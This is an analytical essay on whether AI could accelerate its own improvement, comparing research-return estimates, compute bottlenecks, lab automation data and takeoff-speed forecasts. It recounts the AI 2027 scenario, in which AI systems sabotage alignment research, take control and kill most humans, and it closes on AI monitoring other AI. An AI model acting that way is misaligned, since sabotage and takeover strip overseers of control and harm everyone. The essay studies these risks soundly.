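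Forecasters rely most on data from image recognition. The research group Epoch AI found that the efficiency of image recognition systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of the return on this effort was 1.4. At that value, each doubling would take AI researchers 18 per cent less time than the one before. But the return could plausibly be as low as 0.8, in which case each doubling would take 19 per cent longer.

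Eth and Davidson also cite less relevant fields. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several later estimates with a new one based mainly on the cost of running language models.

| Field | Central estimate of λ/β | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
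| Linear programming (an optimization method) | 1.1 | not given | Forethought |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 | not given | Forethought |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | not given | Forethought |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which makes an explosion look likelier than Thorstad's examples from drug research and chipmaking do. But nearly all the reported ranges include 1, and none of them account for two weaknesses in the method. Counting researchers misses changes in how good they are, and most of the studies measure the computing power needed to train a system, although the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run it.

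A more serious problem is that computing power grew throughout these periods. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that better methods have helped large models more than small ones. If a method gives its full benefit only in a larger model, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could discover it but gain little from it. Without new chips, the return would then be lower than it was in the past.

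For anyone worried about speed, the threshold also matters less than it seems. Eth and Davidson describe a case with a return of 0.7, well below 1, in which the first doubling takes one month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress keeps slowing, but AI software still improves about 30-fold in under a year.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

AI research consists of thinking and experiments. A company that automates its researchers gets far more thinking, but no more chips to run experiments on. Better thinking can replace some experiments, because a good researcher wastes fewer of them, but even a million researchers would make little progress with only one chip.

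Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input replaces another. Here it is the percentage by which companies increase the computing power they use per employee when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power. If it is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a fixed number of chips, and Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion then requires only that λ be larger than β. If it is below 1, a fixed number of chips limits research effort, however much thinking is added. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

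The estimates of the elasticity come from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and two ways of analysing them gave opposite answers.

In the first analysis, companies buy computing power. Its price fell steeply relative to wages over this period, and companies used much more of it per employee. Companies appear to have substituted computing power for employees, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

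In the second case, companies buy experiments on a scale close to that of the best current models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies in this case seem to have bought more computing power because their experiments needed it, and the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is not statistically different from zero, which would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

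Whitfill and Wu are unsure which analysis is correct. The first has better data, but if it described research properly, accounting for the computing power that companies used for training should not have changed its result. The second has a weakness in its data, because Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power most companies used for research and assumed it was always one-third of what a company used for training. For this analysis, that amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they admit that its estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for experiments in 2024 and 10 per cent for final training runs. Using the wrong fraction would not matter if the true one had stayed constant,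 but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The first estimate isn't robust either. It drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently. In their model, whether an explosion happens depends on whether this number is above or below 1, yet they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

Forethought expects companies to find ways around a shortage of chips, since better algorithms also let experiments run on less computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this might not help. If a new method halves the computing power an experiment needs, a company can run twice as many of the old experiments. But it will probably also use the method to train a more capable model on the same chips, and an experiment on the scale of that model takes as many chips as before. The loop avoids this limit only if AIs that do research get better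 at predicting from small experiments how a large model will behave. Human researchers already do this to some extent, and nobody has shown how much better AI could be at it.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. This lets them avoid deciding how thinking and experiments combine. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that research effort and efficiency have both tripled each year. Progress can therefore accelerate without more people or chips only if doubling efficiency at least doubles research effort. That works out to about 15 per cent more research for each of the 4.5 points.

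They then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain.

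The 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answer is very likely an overestimate. Making staff four times as productive also does not quadruple research, because research needs chips too. And Anthropic's staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If it rose steadily from 3 to 15 per cent, the average would still be 9, and the loop would have just reached the threshold.

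The threshold is at least as uncertain. It depends on how fast algorithms have been getting more efficient, and the paper itself lists very different estimates for this. Putting some of them into its formula, with everything else unchanged, gives these results:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Gain in research needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (the authors' choice) | 15% |
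| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, even 9 per cent would be enough. Other evidence raises the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power that it uses for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than the authors assume, the same improvement in algorithms has taken more effort, so the return to research is lower. Their conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain its own acceleration is reasonable, but the calculation is only weak evidence for it.

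The loop could also pass the threshold and then fall back below it. AI may be very good at improving some parts of the process, such as the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already uses half of what the chips can do, AI can at most double its efficiency, and progress then depends on the parts that AI helps with less. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI progress might speed up mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and be much slower on messier work.

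### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Tadepalli objects that the standard model treats all researchers as interchangeable. It implies, for example, that enough first-year computer-science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is implausible, it is also implausible that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

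An intelligence explosion requires AI to become more efficient and to learn new tasks quickly enough. If it learns too slowly, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. Without efficiency gains, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both returns must be above 1 for an explosion.

He divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, and gets a return of 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. The return for capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. He then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

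His more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws. Knowing how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The same unknown also determines the answer in the table of thresholds above.

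The high return for capability rests on a bold assumption. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. He assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and that research has the same mix of short and long tasks as the 96 in METR's tests. On these assumptions, every doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. But METR did not choose its tasks to represent what AI researchers do, and some of the researchers' work, such as deciding which project to drop, may be hard for reasons that have little to do with length.

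Tadepalli also leaves out experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second analysis is right, a shortage of chips could prevent an explosion in many of the draws that he counts as explosions. He could also be counting too few explosions, because in his model AI never does all the research, and an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task.

He suggests that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should limit gains in efficiency, since lowering that return by about 6 per cent from his central estimate would be enough. This follows from the model, but a regulator could not act on it yet. Nobody can measure efficiency well enough to tell whether the return is 1.07 or half that, so a rule to cut it by 6 per cent might be unnecessary or far too weak.

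### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic has the kind of data that could replace Tadepalli's assumption about tasks. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it described an index of how far AI has automated the company's research and development, based on 378 kinds of task weighted by staff time. Claude led less than 1 per cent of this work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, under human supervision. However, Anthropic published only the totals and used its own models to rate the tasks.

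The share of work that Claude leads rose from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, but that share does not measure the speed of research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the remaining 74 per cent as fast as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if people have to spend a lot of time checking what Claude does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

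Other measures have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but research output need not have grown as much. In METR's survey of technical workers, people thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, far less than the fourfold gain at Anthropic. A comparison of decisions about what to do next in a research project gives better evidence that AI can help with the hard parts. Claude Mythos Preview's choices beat those of human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

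Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain "roughly an order of magnitude" larger than the fourfold one it observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strongly disagrees and guesses that people working five times as fast would be enough. If progress rises as a fixed power of the speed at which people work, a true fourfold gain would speed it up by about 30 per cent on Anthropic's estimate and about 80 per cent on Redwood's. The two disagree about how much AI research depends on labour, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

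Progress in AI has sped up, but that does not prove that AI's help with research caused it. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the faster trend in its index to early 2024. That was a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, so AI's help with research can hardly have started the trend. Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. In September, Amodei claimed that AI's own help was behind the latest speed-up, which is more recent than the one Epoch AI dates to 2024. His claim fits the sudden rise in Anthropic's index, but he gave outsiders no measurement that separates AI's help from the effect of more chips and staff.

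Outsiders depend on the companies for nearly all of this evidence. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the companies' voluntary releases patchy and warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Some of the missing information would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If most of them said that doubling the researchers alone would add little progress, a million AI researchers would probably spend much of their time waiting for computing power.

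## How fast would it go? Popular accounts and technical forecasts compared

If AI speeds up its own improvement, the process could take anywhere from an afternoon to several decades. Popular writers tend to describe it taking hours or days. Forecasters who try to calculate its length mostly estimate between a few months and a few years, but they disagree, and their figures are hard to compare because they use different events to mark the start and end.

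### Three questions about speed

Someone who asks how fast the singularity will come may be asking when AI systems will take over AI research, how quickly AI will improve after that, or how quickly the rest of the world will change. The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. For example, AI could overtake people within months of taking over the research, while most hospitals and farms go on as before for years.

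The wider world would probably lag because it depends on physical work. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI systems write better AI software, design better chips, and help build more chip factories. Software can improve without new factories, so a software explosion could end before the two chip loops have much effect. If better software alone does not get AI very far, progress depends on how quickly factories are built, and the takeoff lasts years.

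The best-known recent scenario, *AI 2027*, separates the three questions more clearly than its title, which might suggest that everything happens in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Lifland and others at what is now the AI Futures Project. Lifland went through the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In the scenario, AI systems come close to automating all coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence about a year later. Robots begin to build more robots in 2028. By 2030 AI systems effectively control everything, and in the ending Kokotajlo and his coauthors thought more likely, the AI systems then kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon.

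### Speeds in popular writing

Vinge's essay, also published as *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), mixes several time scales. He thought people might see the old rules thrown away "in the blink of an eye". He mentioned a story by the science-fiction writer Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours, and he expected the post-human era to have begun a month or two after the breakthrough, or perhaps a day or two. Yet just after the "blink of an eye" remark, he wrote that developments once thought a million years away would likely happen in the next century. The two time scales are compatible only if they apply to different things, presumably the loss of control and its consequences, but Vinge did not separate them. He expected rapid change because smarter minds would create still smarter ones on an ever shorter time scale. This explains why each step might be shorter than the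 last, but not how long the first would take.

The most vivid takeoff scene comes from the first part of Urban's series, quoted in the blog post *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*. In it, after decades of work, a computer understands the world as well as a four-year-old does. Within an hour it produces a theory that unites general relativity and quantum mechanics, which no physicist has managed. Ninety minutes later it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human.

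Urban does not explain what "170,000 times more intelligent" means. If it means doubling some ability about 17 times, starting at the human level, each doubling takes roughly five minutes, while training a leading model currently takes months. The scene therefore requires a machine that can improve enormously without a new training run, new chips or slow experiments, and settle a hard question in physics using only existing data.

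In the second part of his Wait But Why article, Urban describes the same acceleration with his staircase. A machine might take years to climb from the chimpanzee's step to the next one, but only hours per step once it is two steps above people. Ten steps above them, it might climb four steps every second. Later in that part, however, he reports a 2013 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who asked AI experts how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median estimates were a 10 per cent chance that it would take two years or less and a 75 per cent chance of 30 years or less. Urban guesses from these figures that the experts would have given a 50 per cent chance of about 20 years or less.

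Twenty years is about 70,000 times as long as the two and a half hours in Urban's scene. Urban presents the scene only as a possibility, and a 10 per cent chance of a two-year takeoff is high enough to take seriously. But the survey doesn't support a takeoff of hours, and readers are much more likely to remember a toddler-level AI solving physics than the survey's median.

### Definitions and early models

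The usual names for takeoff speeds come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which measures the time from roughly human-level machine intelligence to a system far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff unlikely.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, used the same words differently in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, so it takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano's "slow" takeoff could transform the economy within five or six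 years, which Bostrom would call moderate. Christiano wanted to emphasize that very powerful AI would probably change the world a great deal before extremely powerful AI arrived.

Anyone can check his test against published statistics, but it applies only to the question about the wider world. A company could build a superintelligence in its own data centres while factories, shops and farms carried on as usual, and output figures would not show the change until afterwards. The test can therefore help historians classify a takeoff, but it is a poor way to get warning of one.

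In his 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson's central estimate was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value, to AI that could do all of them. In his model, AI can do more tasks as its effective compute grows. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms. It rises with more spending, better chips and better software, and AI increasingly helps to improve the chips and software.

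The model is now mainly of historical interest. AI companies have since concentrated on coding and on their own research, so AI might take over its own development while it can still do only a small part of other people's work. The choice of starting point would then matter a great deal. If AI automated AI research first, most of Davidson's takeoff could happen after that, and the takeoff could be much shorter than three years.

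*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a 2025 paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, deals with that case. Their model starts when AI can do all AI research and assumes that the company gets no more chips. They ran it with many combinations of values because they were unsure how much the automation would speed up research at first, how quickly ideas would get harder to find and how far software could improve. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that software would advance by more than three years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, in less than a year, and about 20 per cent likely that it would advance by more than ten years' worth in that time.

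About three years of progress separate GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, from the leading models of 2026. Making that much progress in one year would be a sharp speed-up, but it would not necessarily produce a superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden thus consider an explosion in the loose sense likely, and one that leaves everyone far behind within a year possible but not likely.

### How the forecast behind *AI 2027* has changed

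*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, starts with a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. It gives a median estimate of about one year from there to superintelligence, with wide error margins, assuming companies do not increase the computing power they use for training.

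This forecast gives the story less independent support than readers may think. Lifland told AXRP that the team worked out its timelines and takeoff forecasts rather late. Doubling or halving the speed of the story's takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting, so the forecasts changed little besides the spacing of some milestones. They mostly explain why the authors had found the story's pace believable. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

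Lifland also described a problem with writing such scenarios. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely event will never include it, even though the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about two in three. The *AI 2027* team therefore included unlikely events on purpose, and Lifland thinks they should perhaps have included more. China's theft of an AI model in the story is best read as one example of the sort of thing that might happen.

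The forecast dates have moved later, then earlier. When the team began writing in 2024, Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of AGI was 2027, but it had moved somewhat later by publication. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI is an automated coder if an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

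In August 2026 the AI Futures Project explained a simple way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the calculation uses the uplift minus 1 and assumes this number doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The number then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

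The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows. Kokotajlo regards 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest possible value, and METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With his other guesses unchanged, the automated coder arrives in the spring of 2030 if the present uplift is 1.04, and in the autumn of 2027 if it is the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

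The project also extrapolated AI companies' revenue and METR's measurements of AI's ability to complete long tasks. All three methods gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people guessed the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what they already believed.

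The August revision also changed how the model handles takeoff. The earlier version let an AI benefit from better software as soon as somebody discovered it. The new version accounts for the training the AI needs first, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The three forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. Kokotajlo and Lifland made the takeoff faster, Lifland mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips. For a similar reason, their colleague Brendan Halstead capped most of his simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years. But he also gave a quarter of them a minimum length of six months, because real research has more steps that must happen in sequence than a simplified model includes. These adjustments are sensible, but they mean that much of the final forecast is judgement.

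The project also compared the scenario with events up to that summer. Depending on the measure, AI was progressing at about 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. This is a good result for a forecast that many people considered absurdly fast, though the comparison covers only the early part of the story, before any intelligence explosion. *AI 2027* also got some things clearly wrong. For example, it had China's leaders bringing the country's AI companies together in one project by mid-2026, and nothing like that seems to have happened.

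### An essay between the two genres

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its chapter on takeoff, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, opens by comparing AGI to the atomic bomb and superintelligence to the far more destructive hydrogen bomb. It also borrows an illustration from Urban, but most of the chapter consists of estimates and replies to objections.

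Aschenbrenner calculates that the computing power he expected companies to have by 2027 could run about 100 million AI researchers, each doing the work of one human. A leading laboratory employed a few hundred human researchers, so this would increase research effort roughly a million-fold. Research would speed up by much less, because the AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. He assumes only that they would use the chips at least ten times as well as people do, by avoiding errors and choosing experiments better. Algorithms had been getting about ten times more efficient every two years, so at ten times that pace they would become 100,000 times more efficient in one year.

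If a million times the effort yields ten times the progress, each tenfold increase in researchers speeds progress up by a little under 50%. This looks cautious, but nobody has observed research effort growing on such a scale, and in one of Whitfill and Wu's two analyses, extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments. Aschenbrenner thinks the best form of this objection comes from his friend James Bradbury, who argues that academic AI researchers outnumber those in the leading companies yet contribute less to frontier progress, presumably because they have too few chips. Aschenbrenner answers that most academics were working on other problems and don't know the companies' methods. That is probably true, but lack of computing power may be one reason they chose other problems.

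He concludes that an overnight explosion is implausible. He mainly expects vastly superhuman AI to follow fully automated research within a year, though it might take only a few months or as long as a few years. He also describes a more gradual path, in which the last tenth of a researcher's job proves hard to automate. In that scenario, AI speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, by 3 times or more a year later, and by 10 times or more in 2028 or 2029. The first of these stages matches the AI Futures Project's estimates for the summer of 2026 fairly well, but the later stages are still guesses.

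Aschenbrenner distinguishes the explosion in AI research from its later effects on the economy. He expects robotics to delay those effects by a few years at most, after which the economy would grow by 30 per cent or more a year and double in under three years. He thinks that laws may keep human doctors and lawyers in their jobs for a while even if AI is much better at the work, but that military competition would remove such barriers wherever armies are involved.

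| Account | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity* | Someone creates greater-than-human intelligence | The post-human era has begun | A day or two, or a month or two | Smarter minds make still smarter ones ever faster |
| Urban's takeoff scene | AI understands the world like a four-year-old | AI is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human | At most two and a half hours | No step needs new chips or a long training run |
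| Experts surveyed in 2013, in Wait But Why | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | 10% chance of two years or less, 75% of 30 years or less | None stated |
| Bostrom | Roughly human level | Far beyond humanity's combined intellect | Fast: minutes to days. Moderate: months or years. Slow: decades or centuries | Depends on how hard each further gain is |
| Christiano | World output doubles in four years | World output doubles in one year | "Slow" if they come in this order, "fast" if the four-year doubling never happens first | Powerful AI shows up in world output |
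| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do all of them | About three years | Effective compute determines what AI can do |
| Situational Awareness | AI does all AI research | Vastly superhuman AI | About a year or less, possibly a few years | AI researchers use chips ten times as well |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI does all AI research | Three or ten years of normal progress | Under a year, with a chance of about 60% or 20% | No additional chips |
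| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Median about one year | No increase in computing power for training |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Somewhat longer than in the model's previous version | Better methods require new training, and nobody slows AI down |

Among the accounts that give a duration, the short ones come from texts without a calculation. They could still be right, since a model can leave out whatever would make a takeoff sudden. But Urban's scene gives no reason to expect a takeoff within hours, and Aschenbrenner, who argues at length that an explosion is coming, rejects that speed.

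### What researchers and forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Seventeen described much the same path to automated research, in which AI first speeds up people's work, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole cycles of research alone. Their predictions diverged at that point. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Yet 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

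The shortage of computing power came up in 11 interviews and the shortage of data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because a machine can easily produce any number of ideas. If a company's million AI researchers cannot judge ideas, it has to test them all on its limited chips, which slows progress.

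Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants explained this difference in several ways. Company researchers said they had watched one confident objection after another fail within a couple of years. Academics said that their profession rewards criticism, and one said that colleagues who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots. Sceptics added that companies have to impress investors, and several participants noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. These explanations are all plausible, so neither group's opinion is an unbiased forecast.

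The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed. They found ten of them through recommendations or contacts in a training programme for alignment research. They also did not ask how many months or years a takeoff would last, so the study contains no expert median to compare with the one in *AI 2027*.

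On a different question, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent or greater chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He did not expect this in 2026. His evidence comes from many tests of skills that AI research needs. In one, Anthropic asks its models to speed up the training code for a small language model. A human researcher is expected to take four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Claude Opus 4 achieved a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold one in April 2026. In another test, AI systems improve small models through further training. The best systems scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions made by professional teams.

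Clark argues that most AI research is unglamorous work, such as enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and repairing it, so AI may not need brilliant ideas to do it. He admits that AI does not yet come up with radically new ideas. The standard example of machine insight is still a move that surprised Go experts, made ten years earlier by Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Clark counts the lack of a more impressive example since then slightly against his view. Even if he is right about 2028, his estimate does not cover how long superintelligence would take after that.

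According to Wait But Why, the 2013 survey by Müller and Bostrom also asked experts for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

Clark and the median expert of 2013 could both be right. AI might do all AI research by 2028 and still need about 12 more years to match people at other intellectual work. But the experts made their forecasts 13 years before Clark made his, when none of the systems he cites existed, so their dates are weak evidence about how fast AI is moving now.

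### The pace measured so far

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of progress before any takeoff. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from that time. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 per cent. It does not measure how long the AI itself works.

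Clark lists the best results by year.

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 (High) | about 6 hours |
| 2026, by May | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

From 2022 to 2025 the horizon grew roughly exponentially, increasing eight- to tenfold each year. In an intelligence explosion the doubling time would keep shrinking, but that would be hard to detect in a few years of uneven data.

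The measured doubling time also depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks that January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, though the models had not changed. At 109 days the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, and at 89 days about 17-fold. The estimated horizon for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent.

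METR considers measurements of any horizon above about 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. This is a serious problem because forecasters expect the interesting part to begin above that level. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, thought a horizon of about 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable, according to Clark. Reaching 100 hours from 12 would take about three doublings, or nine months at the faster pace. Even if a model had reached that level, METR could not have confirmed it without longer tasks. METR also measures some models late or not at all because its capacity is limited.

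Even a reliable horizon of 100 hours would not show how close automated research is. The AI Futures Project lists this as a main weakness of its older forecasts, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. One researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that he would plan for the horizon to double every four months, and named 40-hour tasks as the milestone to watch. In the summer of 2025 he thought that milestone might be five doublings away, which would put it in spring 2027. But an AI that reached it would complete week-long tasks only half the time, which is far short of running a research programme for a year.

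### How much time people would have to steer

Bostrom chose his three takeoff speeds according to what people could do during each. In a takeoff of hours or days, nobody has time to deliberate, so the outcome depends on preparations people have already made. Over months or years, people can respond but have little time to study the problem. Over decades, they can train experts and build new institutions.

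A very fast takeoff therefore weakens every plan that involves learning along the way. An AI adviser would be of little use, since its users could not check its advice before the next version replaced it. A rule that makes companies wait 60 days between models would work only if the machine obeyed it. Two opposite proposals from earlier in the debate become more attractive. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop development before the takeoff can begin, and Goertzel would already have a guardian in place. Both proposals require people to be right the first time. If the takeoff lasts a year or more, Amodei's plan to test and correct each new model becomes possible, though it may not be enough.

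In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a year-long takeoff leaves time for about one major decision. As Lifland told AXRP, staff at the leading company notice that its AI seems to be sabotaging alignment research. Someone resigns and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company staff votes to slow down. They use their lead over China, which is only a few months, to switch to a safer way of building AI. The switch works, but they cannot be sure it will when they make it. Lifland and his co-authors tried for a while to write an ending in which alignment takes longer than two or three months to solve, but could not make the international politics believable.

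The number of steps in a takeoff matters as well as its length. Situational Awareness raises the possibility that a company would do only one or two large training runs during the year of the explosion and save up its discoveries for them. If algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient and the company applies this in two equal steps, each new model gets a roughly 300-fold gain. With ten steps, each gain is about threefold. The takeoff lasts a year either way, but with smaller steps, lessons from one model are much more likely to apply to the next. A regulator who can't lengthen the takeoff might still make it safer by requiring smaller steps.

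People can also use the time only if they know that the takeoff has begun. Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves. The study's summary gives the count as 17 of 25, while its main text gives it as half of the 20 who clearly answered the question. The companies' reasons would include keeping an advantage over rivals and saving scarce chips for research. Others expected that companies would have to release the systems to earn revenue. If the first group is right, an eight-month takeoff might leave a government only two or three months to react.

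A slow takeoff can still be dangerous. The decline in human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could take decades and still be irreversible. But a decline that slow would give people many chances to notice and object, and time to test AI advisers on decisions whose results they can see.

These durations depend partly on what people choose to do. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has stated explicitly that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Kokotajlo's dates are therefore not evidence about whether people could make the takeoff longer, and Lifland, who produces such forecasts with him, wants governments to try.

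## Can AI systems be trusted to help?

A slow takeoff would give people time to test AI advisers, but it would not make people better at judging the advice. Many people want AI's help with alignment because the work may be too large and too urgent for humans to do alone. But if they cannot do the work themselves, they may also be unable to tell whether an AI system has done it properly. Asking a second AI system does not solve this problem, because somebody then has to judge its answer.

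This circularity already matters in practice. Before late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models to interpret the inner workings of other models, monitor their reasoning and spot misuse, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*

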